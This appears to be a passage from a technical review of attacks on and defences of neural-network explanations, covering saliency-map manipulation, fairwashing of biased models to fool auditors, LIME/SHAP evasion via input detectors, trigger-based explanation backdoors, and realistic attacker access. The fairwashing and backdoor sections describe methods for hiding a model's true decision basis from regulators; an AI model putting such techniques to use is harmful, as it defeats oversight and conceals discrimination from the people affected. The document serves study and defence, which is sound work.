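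Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, object that β-smoothing uses one network to classify and another to explain, which "defeats the purpose of the explanation". This is a serious objection because, with $\beta = 1$, a unit that receives an input of zero outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and such differences can build up over many layers. The method doesn't even guarantee that the softplus copy predicts the same class, although a defender could easily check. SmoothGrad avoids this problem by using the deployed network, but its map describes the network's average behaviour around the image, not at the image itself.

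A defender could also deploy the softplus network and use it for both predictions and explanations. The loss in accuracy may be small. When Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in their CIFAR-10 network and retrained it, its accuracy stayed at 73%. That accuracy is low by current standards, so the result may not hold for better classifiers.

Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), describes tangent space projection, another way to clean up a map after computing it. The projection keeps only the part of the map that lies along directions in which real data vary. In the example, if $x_2$ were always zero in real data, the projection would remove the share of $x_2$ from the map at every point. The resulting map describes the deployed network, but only for changes that occur in the data. Noppel doesn't test this method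 against an attack.

### Averaging several methods

Rieger and Hansen averaged the maps from several explanation methods after scaling each map to sum to one. They expected the average to be harder to manipulate because a perturbation designed for one method often fails on another. When they attacked guided backpropagation, for example, the LRP map of the same image changed much less.

They also tested an attacker who knows exactly which methods go into the average and attacks the average itself. They used 100 images and the VGG-16 classifier, and measured how much closer the attack brought each map to its target:

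| Map under attack | Gain in correlation with the target | Gain in overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The average was clearly harder to manipulate, but a gain of 0.54 is still a large change. Rieger and Hansen (2020) still wrote in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* that the explanation stays robust even when the attacker knows everything. They mostly kept the attack settings of Dombrowski and colleagues, so an attack tuned to the average might do better.

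Their mathematical argument for averaging doesn't explain the result. For any fixed map $T$, and maps $E_1, \dots, E_J$ with average $\bar E$,

$$\frac{1}{J} \sum_j \|T - E_j\|^2 = \|T - \bar E\|^2 + \frac{1}{J} \sum_j \|\bar E - E_j\|^2$$

Rieger and Hansen take $T$ to be a hypothetical true explanation. The last term can't be negative, so the average is at least as close to the truth as a typical single map. But the equation also holds if $T$ is the attacker's target, so the average is at least as close to the target too. The defence more likely works because one perturbation has to move several maps at once, and a change that moves one map toward the target may move another away from it.

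Rieger and Hansen avoid the problem they point out in β-smoothing, because all the maps they average come from the deployed network. The average is harder to interpret, though, because the methods measure different things. As a practical test, Rieger and Hansen covered the regions with the highest scores in a map and measured how quickly the network's output fell. On five ImageNet classifiers, an average of five methods scored at least as well as the best single method, but it had no clear advantage on MNIST.

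### Penalising curvature during training

Other defences change the network. Noppel describes smooth surface regularisation, which adds the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (in absolute value) to the training loss. This eigenvalue is the rate at which the gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest, so when it is small, no short step can change the gradient much.

The penalty applies only at the points where training computes it. In the opening example, the Hessian is zero at $x_2 = 0$, so a penalty at that point alone would miss the ripple. Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC) instead draws random images near each training image and penalises differences in the length and direction of their gradients. Another method, ATEX, trains the network to behave almost linearly when the image moves at right angles to its smoothed gradient.

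Random neighbours may still miss the worst case. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with robust attribution regularisation (RAR), which finds an adversarial example $x'$ for each training image $x$ and minimises

$$L(x', y) + \lambda\, \|\text{IG}(x, x')\|_1$$

$\text{IG}(x, x')$ uses integrated gradients to divide the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the pixels. If one pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the total loss stays the same, but the penalty is 6. Training therefore discourages changes that alter the explanation but cancel out in the prediction.

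Noppel writes that Chen and colleagues measured the stability of their maps with the same attack they had used in training, that of Ghorbani and colleagues, and tested the predictions with a separate attack. They didn't test whether one image could defeat both the map and the prediction. Noppel also points out that a network with the same map for every image would have perfectly stable explanations, and that RAR doesn't rule this out when applied to maps in general.

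### Training on attacks against the explanation

Noppel extended adversarial training to explanations. At each step, the training program attacks the current network's prediction, its Grad-CAM map, or both. It then updates the weights so that the altered image gets the correct label and a map close to the one that the original network gave for the unaltered image. For the version based on PGD, the loss is

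$$L(x', y) + \lambda\, \|h_\theta(x') - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the map from the network in training and $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the map from the original network. Two other versions extend TRADES and MART, which refine ordinary adversarial training.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a small ResNet-20 network and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the table below, the attacker tries to make the Grad-CAM map show a square while either keeping the prediction or trying to change it. An attack on the map counts as successful if the map's distance to the square is below a threshold, which Noppel derived from the judgments of seven people.

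| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Square appears, class kept | Square appears, class also attacked | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | – |
| Ordinary PGD training | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 91 |
| Ordinary TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 96 |
| Ordinary MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95 |
| Explanation-aware PGD | 71.0%, 77.8% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 607 |
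| Explanation-aware TRADES | 88.1%, 81.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 589 |
| Explanation-aware MART | 83.5%, 80.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 606 |
| RAR, adapted to Grad-CAM | 87.1%, 82.1% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 22.2% | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 31.1% | 120 |

(Where a row has two accuracies, Noppel trained separate networks for the two attacks.)

Ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't use explanations, almost completely prevented both attacks on the explanation map. The explanation-aware versions took more than six times as long, and three of the four failed when the attacker kept the prediction unchanged. Noppel concludes in the thesis that attacks aiming for a specific map no longer work after explanation-aware training, which doesn't fit these three results.

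Ordinary training also protected the predictions better. When the attacker targeted both the prediction and the explanation, accuracy was 32% to 38% with ordinary training, 26% to 30% with the explanation-aware methods, and below 4% with ATEX and CRC. A network trained with explanation-aware TRADES stopped the class-preserving attack and kept 88.1% accuracy on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell to 3% when an attacker also targeted the prediction.

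Noppel calls ATEX and CRC ineffective, but they cut the success rate of the class-preserving attack by more than half. They were at a disadvantage because neither was designed for Grad-CAM, and the ATEX settings came from a different network. ATEX is also by far the slowest method. It takes about 42 hours for 200 passes through the data, while ordinary adversarial training takes about 15 minutes for ten passes.

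These tests were partly adaptive. For every defended network, Noppel searched again for the best step size and balance between the two goals, then ran 500 steps per attack. But all the attacks used PGD, so a defence that masks gradients could still look better than it is. The evidence is also limited to small images and one explanation method. Explanations of larger images should be harder to protect, by the argument about dimension.

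Noppel leaves open why ordinary adversarial training works so well. The attacks used in training seem to matter more than the extra term for the map. When explanation-aware PGD training used attacks against the prediction, the class-preserving attack later produced the square on at most 2% of images, compared with 99% or more when training used attacks that kept the prediction.

The opening example suggests one possible reason. A ripple of 0.01 in one feature barely affects the output, but if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image had such a ripple, an attacker could raise all the ripples at once and change the output by about 31 without exceeding the budget of 8/255. Adversarial training penalises a change that large, so it would tend to flatten the ripples, even though its objective doesn't include stable explanations. This is a guess, and a less certain one for Grad-CAM, which doesn't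 use the gradient at the pixels.

With any of these training methods, the explanation comes from the deployed network itself, which avoids the mismatch that β-smoothing creates. But the training changes the network, and ordinary adversarial training changed the maps of unperturbed images more than attacks on the trained networks did. The average squared difference from the original network's maps was 0.036 to 0.047, while an attacker trying to change the trained network's maps in any way could change them by only a further 0.017 to 0.023.

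If the new network relies on different parts of the image, its map should be different. Explanation-aware training pushes the map back towards the old one, so the network could learn to produce a similar map even though it now makes the decision in another way. Noppel raises a similar concern about networks trained to match maps drawn by people. A defender could test for this by covering the highlighted regions and checking whether the class score falls.

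## What can someone who controls the model do to its explanations?

Noppel's explanation-aware training pushes a network's map towards the one its owner wants. A dishonest owner can use the same technique to hide how the network decides. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the example of a developer who discovers that an income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer retrains the model until its explanation no longer shows either feature, instead of fixing the bias. A regulator can check the model's accuracy on fresh data but sees only the new explanation. Making a biased model look fair is called fairwashing.

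Heo and colleagues built such a model from a public dataset on adult incomes. LRP assigned race and sex high importance before the retraining and low importance afterwards, while the model's accuracy stayed essentially the same.

### Fine-tuning against the explanation

Their main experiments used three pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Starting from the original weights $w_0$, they continued training with the loss

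$$L_{\text{class}}(w) + \lambda\, L_{\text{map}}(w, w_0)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the predictions accurate. The second is small when the maps look the way the attacker wants. This attack changes the weights once and affects even images the attacker has never seen, whereas an attack on inputs usually needs a new perturbation for each image.

Heo and colleagues tried three "passive" versions, which make the map uninformative. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks have the same goals as Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks, while the location attack pulls every map towards a fixed pattern, such as a frame around the edge of the image.

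An "active" version swaps the maps of two classes. Heo and colleagues made composite pictures containing an elephant and a fire truck, and trained the network so that its map for "African elephant" highlighted the truck and its map for "fire truck" highlighted the elephant.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The first figure in each cell is for an attack on LRP and the second for an attack on Grad-CAM:

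| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 87.5%, 89.2% | 83.2%, 97.3% | 26.6%, 81.8% |
| Top-k | 96.3%, 96.0% | 61.5%, 99.9% | 53.8%, 98.3% |
| Centre of mass | 99.9%, 81.0% | 63.3%, 67.3% | 51.9%, 72.7% |
| Swap, map for "elephant" | 94.5%, 1.0% | 34.0%, 76.0% | 0%, 4.0% |
| Swap, map for "fire truck" | 95.0%, 70.0% | 31.5%, 87.5% | 0%, 0% |

The passive attacks mostly worked, while the swap's success depended heavily on the network and the explanation method. Heo and colleagues set the thresholds for success, so the differences between the percentages are more informative than their exact values. They computed these LRP maps at a late layer, where manipulation was easier than at the pixels.

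The original networks classified 72.4% to 76.1% of the validation images correctly. Manipulation lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, with an average of 1.6. A regulator who had never seen the original network would have no reason to find the manipulated network's accuracy suspicious.

An attack on one explanation method often affected others. Averaged over the nine passive settings, training a model to fool LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 45% of images, while training it to fool Grad-CAM fooled LRP on 15%. When the swap attack on ResNet50 targeted LRP, it changed the Grad-CAM maps more often than the LRP maps.

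Heo and colleagues tested whether the retraining had changed how the networks decide, which could make the new maps accurate. They took a DenseNet121 after a top-k attack on Grad-CAM, disturbed parts of each image in the order of importance given by a map, and measured how quickly the class score fell. The scores of the original and manipulated networks fell almost identically when the order came from the original map. When it came from the new map, the scores fell more slowly than with a random order. The manipulated network therefore still relied on the old regions, and its map highlighted pixels that mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

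Adversarial training protected Grad-CAM maps well against altered inputs, but it did not prevent this attack. Heo and colleagues manipulated an adversarially trained ResNet50 and kept its accuracy under PGD. This is unsurprising because the attacker here owns the network, and adversarial training constrains a network only while its owner keeps to the training objective.

SmoothGrad was harder to fool. On VGG19, producing a convincing false map lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five highest scores) by about ten percentage points. But in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) repeated the manipulation on smaller tasks, including digits and chest X-rays, with no loss of accuracy. They trained networks whose input gradients highlighted the top left corner of every image. The SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became unreadable,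 although the training had targeted only the plain gradient.

### Directions that the data never test

Suppose a model has two inputs that are equal in every real example, such as readings from two identical thermometers in the same place. One version of the model computes $x_1 + x_2$, with weights (1, 1), and another computes $2x_1$, with weights (2, 0):

| Input | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (2, 0) |
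|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| (3, 1), never seen in practice | 4 | 6 |

No test on real data can tell the two apart. But a gradient map gives the inputs 50% each in the first version, and 100% and 0% in the second. In fact, the owner can choose any number $\lambda$ and use

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + \lambda\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The last term is zero on all real data, but it changes the weights to $(1 + \lambda,\, 1 - \lambda)$. With $\lambda = -1$, all the importance moves to the second input.

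Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that image classifiers offer the same freedom on a much larger scale. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real images are thought to lie on or near a curved surface in the space of all possible inputs. Training determines how the classifier's score changes along this surface, but not how it changes in directions that lead off the surface, which are far more numerous.

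Suppose the surface has $d$ dimensions and the input space has $D$. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier with bounded slopes and any target map, there is a second classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the surface and has a gradient map close to the target. If we scale the slopes and the target to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between the second classifier's gradient map and the target is at most $d/D$. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so if they varied in only 30 directions, the limit would be about 0.01.

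The theorem also covers gradient × input and a basic form of LRP. It assumes that the data lie exactly on the surface. It shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a particular network can learn it.

### A bank that hides its bias

Anders and colleagues illustrate the argument with a bank whose loan model uses gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient reveals the discrimination at once. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature, which in this simplified example are always 40% of income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any decision:

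| Feature | Original weight | Share of the map | New weight | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.06% |
| Income | 0.1 | 10% | 400.1 | 28.6% |
| Taxes | 0 | 0% | −1,000 | 71.4% |

The new gradient is mathematically correct, because raising an applicant's income without raising their taxes would change the score enormously. It is misleading because no two real applicants differ in that way. For every applicant, income adds 400.1 times the income to the score and taxes subtract 400 times the income, so together they still contribute only 0.1 times the income. A reader could notice this cancellation in an explanation that shows signed contributions, but absolute values would hide it.

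For image classifiers, nobody can write down the surface, so Anders and colleagues trained the second network $\tilde g$ to imitate the first, $g$, while producing a chosen map $h_t$:

$$\sum_i \|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h_t\|^2$$

The target explanation map was a picture of the number 42. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the explanation maps for test images closely resembled it, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical). Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced the 42 under gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This result is stronger than that of Heo and colleagues because the attacker chose the whole map and also kept the class probabilities nearly the same. But the images were small, and the attacker used the same target for all of them.

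### Projecting the explanation back onto the data

Anders and colleagues proposed tangent space projection as a defence because it removes the parts of the map that point off the surface. In the thermometer example, projecting means replacing both weights with their average, so (1, 1) and (2, 0) both become (1, 1). In the bank example, gender accounts for 88% of the projected map whichever weights the bank uses.

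The defender has to estimate the surface from data. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues found the nearest training images to each test image and fitted a flat plane through them. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used the directions in which its reconstructions could vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe applying the method to ImageNet-sized data as expensive and challenging.

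The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked similar. Anders and colleagues also trained a network to manipulate the projected map directly, but on FashionMNIST this attack was much less successful than the one on the ordinary map.

However, a projected map can't distinguish between features that always occur together. If the two thermometer readings were instead a protected attribute and a lawful criterion that always matched it, the projection would assign half the importance to each, even if the model used only the protected attribute. A court might care which one the model used, even though the decisions would be the same.

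Bhalla and colleagues instead retrain the model before explaining it. They search for the smallest part of each image that preserves the prediction, then adjust the network so that covering the rest makes no difference. The attributions stayed fairly stable even when the original network had been manipulated. As with β-smoothing, the explanation comes from a different network than the one in use. In tests on unmanipulated networks, the retrained and original networks agreed on at least 99.5% of the original images.

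### A model that recognises artificial inputs

LIME and SHAP need no gradients, so a regulator can use them with only black-box access. Both methods send the model altered copies of an input. These copies often look unlike real data, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this difference. LIME adds random noise to each feature, and SHAP replaces some features with typical values from other records. An altered copy may therefore describe a defendant with 2.3 previous convictions, or a combination of age and criminal history that never occurs.

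Slack and colleagues therefore combined three models. A detector, trained on real records and altered copies, decides whether an input is real. If it is, a biased model makes the decision:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ uses only race or gender, and $\psi$ uses only a harmless feature. The explanation method sends the model mostly artificial inputs, so its explanation mostly describes $\psi$. Building the combination doesn't require gradients either, only control over the model the regulator queries.

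They tested the idea on three datasets. COMPAS contains 6,172 defendants from Florida with scores for their risk of reoffending, Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, and German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants. The table shows how often the sensitive feature lost first place in the explanation when $\psi$ used one harmless feature, and how often the combined model made the same decision as the biased one on new records:

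| Dataset | LIME: bias hidden | LIME: same decision | SHAP: bias hidden | SHAP: same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

Deceiving LIME had almost no drawbacks. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the harmless feature received a weight of 0.42.

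Against SHAP, the attack hid the bias every time on Communities and Crime, but the detector mistook so many real records for artificial ones that a quarter of the decisions no longer matched the biased model's. SHAP's attributions must also add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, which tends to spread them over several features. When $\psi$ used two harmless features instead of one, the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases.

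The attack's success depends on the quality of the detector, which Slack and colleagues measured with the F1 score. This score combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME still ranked race as the most important feature when the detector was mediocre, but it became very vulnerable above an F1 of 0.8. The attack began to affect SHAP at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector kept the bias out of SHAP's explanations completely.

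Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value to try to combine the strengths of both. The product resisted the attack until the detector reached an F1 of about 0.75, after which its resistance declined gradually. However, they tested it only with detectors built for LIME or SHAP alone, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. Also, if an attacker reduces the LIME value for race to zero, the product is zero whatever SHAP finds.

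### Explanations that change with a trigger

The manipulations described so far affect every explanation of real data. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained networks that give normal predictions and normal maps unless the input contains a trigger. The trigger can change the map, the prediction or both.

On CIFAR-10, the manipulated networks classified 90.9% to 92.0% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 91.9% for the original. An auditor who examined only ordinary images would see accurate predictions and largely unchanged maps. When the goal included changing the prediction, the trigger succeeded at least 99.6% of the time.

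Noppel and colleagues also attacked a classifier for Android malware. With the trigger present, it labelled all the malware harmless. The ten features an analyst would see ranked as most important were almost always the ones the attackers had chosen, which were common in harmless apps. Without the trigger, the classifier's F1 score was 0.672, compared with 0.679 before the manipulation.

Some defences use Grad-CAM to find triggers. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region and checks whether pasting it into other images changes their class. Its measurements separated images with and without an ordinary trigger at least 97% of the time, but at most 66% of the time when the network had learned to keep the trigger out of the Grad-CAM map. Guessing would give 50%. Februus, which paints over the highlighted region, reduced the success rate of an ordinary trigger from 100% to 6.3%, according to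 Noppel's 2026 thesis. A trigger that the network had learned to keep out of the map still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

In the 2022 experiments, a backdoor made for one explanation method mostly failed on others, which suggested comparing several methods as a defence. The thesis weakens the case for this defence with a network that fooled simple gradients, Grad-CAM and a propagation-based method at once, though the attacker still has to know which methods to target. SmoothGrad slightly reduced the attack's effect until Noppel added it to the training objective. Adding random noise to the input lowered the network's accuracy before it disabled the trigger.

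Poisoning the training data is less reliable than controlling the weights directly. Noppel describes an experiment that planted such a backdoor by altering every batch of training images. It worked in some settings, but changing the graphics card made it fail.

Noppel knows of no work that studies in depth how to detect models with manipulated explanations. The 2022 paper found that these backdoors changed the weights more than ordinary backdoors did. That might help someone who can compare the model with the original network, but an auditor usually has only the submitted network.

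### What an auditor can still check

An explanation that doesn't show race is weak evidence of fairness, since the developer may have produced it on purpose. One that shows race as the main factor still gives an auditor good reason to investigate. Noppel warns that explanations that can be forged can leave a system less secure than it would be without any, because people accept a plausible explanation without looking further.

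The auditor can examine the model's decisions instead of its explanations. The biased COMPAS model of Slack and colleagues labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, so counting the high-risk labels by group would reveal the bias. In the bank example, changing only an applicant's gender from −1 to 1 raises the score by 1.8 both before and after the fairwashing. Real discrimination is often subtler, however. A model may use a feature that correlates with race, or a gap between groups may have a lawful cause. An auditor would most want a trustworthy explanation in these cases.

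Testing the explanation against the model also helps. Disturbing the highlighted pixels would have shown that Heo and colleagues' map was misleading, even without access to the original network, because disturbing random pixels affected the model's output more. But disturbed images are artificial, and a developer could train the model to treat such inputs differently, as Slack and colleagues did. The altered inputs should therefore resemble real data as closely as possible. When Slack and colleagues' detector couldn't tell altered inputs from real data, race again ranked first in the explanation.

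An auditor should also avoid announcing the explanation method in advance. The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, but changing the settings of a single method did not prevent the attack. LIME was just as easy to fool when it used a different distance measure, as was SHAP when it used 5 or 15 groups of typical records instead of the 10 the attackers had assumed.

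The more thorough repairs require more than query access to the model. Projection requires data to estimate the surface, and the method of Bhalla and colleagues requires the model and its full training set. In an audit, the developer under investigation would normally have to supply both.

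## How often does an attacker have full access to a model?

A developer who wants to mislead an auditor already has the weights, the data and the code that produces the explanations. An outsider usually has much less, and the weights alone do not give full access.

### What the attacker needs

| Requirement | To change a prediction | To change an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | yes | yes |
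| Preprocessing, such as resizing or feature encoding | yes | yes |
| Control of the exact input | yes | yes |
| The attribution method | no | yes |
| The method's settings | no | yes |
| A person or system that acts on the explanation | no | yes |

Preprocessing can undo a perturbation. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel of a large photo by 8 levels, up or down, and the service then shrinks the photo tenfold in each direction by averaging. Each value that reaches the network is the mean of 100 pixels. If the signs of the changes are random and independent, the typical change falls from 8 to about 0.8. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can differentiate through it and change all 100 pixels in a block in the same direction.

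An attacker who knows everything about a model may still be unable to control its input freely. For example, a classifier of network traffic might use the number of packets, their average size and the total number of bytes. The third feature is the product of the other two, so an attacker can't change it alone. elShehaby and Matrawy list such constraints among the reasons gradient attacks are hard to carry out on computer networks.

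An attack on an explanation also requires knowing which method and settings produce the heat map shown to the reader, because a manipulation made for one method often fails on another. Changing the heat map has no effect unless a doctor, an analyst or another program uses it, whereas a prediction can trigger an action automatically, as in a mail filter.

### What 271 practitioners reported

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues measured part of this list in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry filled in their anonymous questionnaire. Each described one project and what third parties could access:

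| What third parties could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Access the model itself | 7.7% |
| Send inputs to it | 39.5% |
| See its outputs | 49.1% |
| Access the model and send inputs, as white-box evasion requires | 4.1% |
| The same, without the need for the model | 34.6% |

The model itself was closed to outsiders for 75.5% of respondents, and the rest gave another answer or none. The most common arrangement let outsiders only send inputs and see outputs (32.8%), followed by no access at all (25.1%). Fewer than 100 queries were allowed by 15.6%, a higher but limited number by 13.3%, and any number by 15.5%.

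The 4.1% corresponds to 11 people. Even in a random sample, that would be compatible with a true share of about 2% to 7%, and this sample wasn't random. Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and 77.1% of the respondents' companies were headquartered in North America or Europe. The survey also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. A quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the questions about access but are still counted in the percentages.

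The figure could overstate or understate exposure. It may be too high because it covers only access to the model and the ability to send inputs, not how secret the input encoding was. Respondents were asked about the encoding, but their answers were too uninformative to use. The figure may be too low because it leaves out employees, clients and thieves, and because respondents could report only the routes they knew about. The figure also gives every project equal weight, so a prototype counts as much as a model with millions of users.

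Understanding these attacks doesn't seem to be why companies close their models. Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between respondents' knowledge of AI security and the access outsiders had, and suggest that the business model or the industry may matter more.

The survey is more than three years old, and none of the six kinds of attack it covers targets explanations. It also has no data on how many systems show a saliency map to someone who relies on it.

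### What real attackers do instead

Even attackers who have access may not use it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) compared research on adversarial attacks with what they could learn from industry. The title comes from a research seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

A cybersecurity company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a deep-learning phishing detector in everyday use. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, which experts then had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades. They found no evidence that anyone had used gradients, although a web page may not show how its author made it.

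The second example, Facebook's spam detection system, has four layers, all of which combine machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict is delayed and combines the results of several layers, so a spammer may not learn which layer caught the message, or even that a model was involved. A spammer who knew the weights of one network would still have to get past the rest of the system.

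Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. This is good evidence that expertise can replace gradients, and that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort when people's time is scarce. But the teams had only black-box access, so the contest can't show what they would have done with the weights.

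Researchers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three of them gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

In their 2026 experiments on intrusion detection, elShehaby and Matrawy gave the attacker full knowledge of the neural network, but they call such access "highly unrealistic in real-world deployments". These detectors are internal systems that outsiders can neither inspect nor query. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they also fault earlier reviews for overlooking that modern models keep changing. An attacker who has a model's weights may therefore be computing gradients for a version that is no longer in use.

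### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most applications have no immediate need for a robust model. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one whose accuracy on ordinary inputs is lower by $z$. A fraction $p$ of all inputs are attacks. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

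$$z = pA$$

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, switching to a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs. Defended image classifiers on RobustBench lose at least 4 points on average. At the same 95% accuracy, a 4-point loss is worthwhile only if more than 4.2% of inputs are attacks.

A successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake, however. If an attack costs $c_a$ and an ordinary error $c_n$, the same comparison gives

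$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} = \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,(A-z)}$$

If one input in a thousand is an attack and the loss is 4 points, an attack would have to cost about 44 times as much as an ordinary error. That is easy to imagine at a bank, where an ordinary borrower might repay a loan granted by mistake but a fraudster would move the money abroad.

The model overstates the benefit of robust training, since real defended networks still make many more errors under attack, and it leaves out the cost of training them. Its weak point is $p$, which Raff and colleagues set at about zero for white-box attacks. They rate white-box evasion "impractical", but they chose the values by judgment, not measurement. The rate of attack can also rise once someone publishes a working attack or the target becomes more valuable.

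Raff and colleagues' definition of "white-box" also makes such attackers look rarer. Like NIST's broader definition, it requires the attacker to have the training data, so an attacker who has only the weights counts as "grey-box". Raff and colleagues rate grey-box evasion "realistic".

Their more persuasive argument is that an attacker with this much access usually has an easier option. Someone who can alter a hospital's scans unnoticed could change the patient's record instead. A malware writer can get past antivirus software without gradients by using a standard packing tool, which hides a program's contents. For many companies, Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures, such as checking a random sample of predictions by hand, requiring users to register, or retraining the model every quarter so that a prepared attack stops working. They make exceptions for governments, banks and other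 valuable targets, and for companies whose models end up in other companies' products. They still want other organizations to include robustness in their long-term plans, because adversarial attacks become relatively more attractive as ordinary security improves.

### Where full access is real

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the gradient attack was the easier option. Gmail uses Magika, a small neural network that recognises file types, to help send attachments to the right malware scanner. Google had released Magika as open source, with the same weights as the copy in Gmail, so anyone could download them and read the preprocessing code. The sender of an email also controls every byte of the attachment.

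With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues showed that small changes to a file usually made Magika mistake its type, and that malware altered this way could pass the whole detection system. They did not target real users, and Google has since deployed a version that is much harder to fool. The system had several layers, as Facebook's does, but here one exposed layer decided which scanner examined the file. Nasr and colleagues think many security systems probably depend on components with the same weakness.

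Antivirus products that run on customers' computers give attackers a similar opportunity. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers reverse-engineered one such product, Cylance, and found a list it used to avoid false alarms. Adding text from the list to malicious files made the product accept them. The attack required access to the product but did not require gradients.

Open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, have made full access much more common since the 2023 survey. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US congressional committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that these models are "already widely used across the American economy", although much of this use is hard to track. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley,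 2026), the report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen (*House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

The committees worry mainly about dependence on China and hidden behaviour in the models, not about gradient attacks on the companies that use them. But an attacker who knows which open model a company runs can compute its gradients on their own computer. Identifying the model may be difficult, as it is for regulators, because companies can adapt and rename it and pass it on inside other products.

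In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they further trained third-party models on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker has a model similar to the deployed one but not its exact weights. These cases therefore fall somewhere between white-box and black-box access, so the 48.1% should not be added to the 4.1%.

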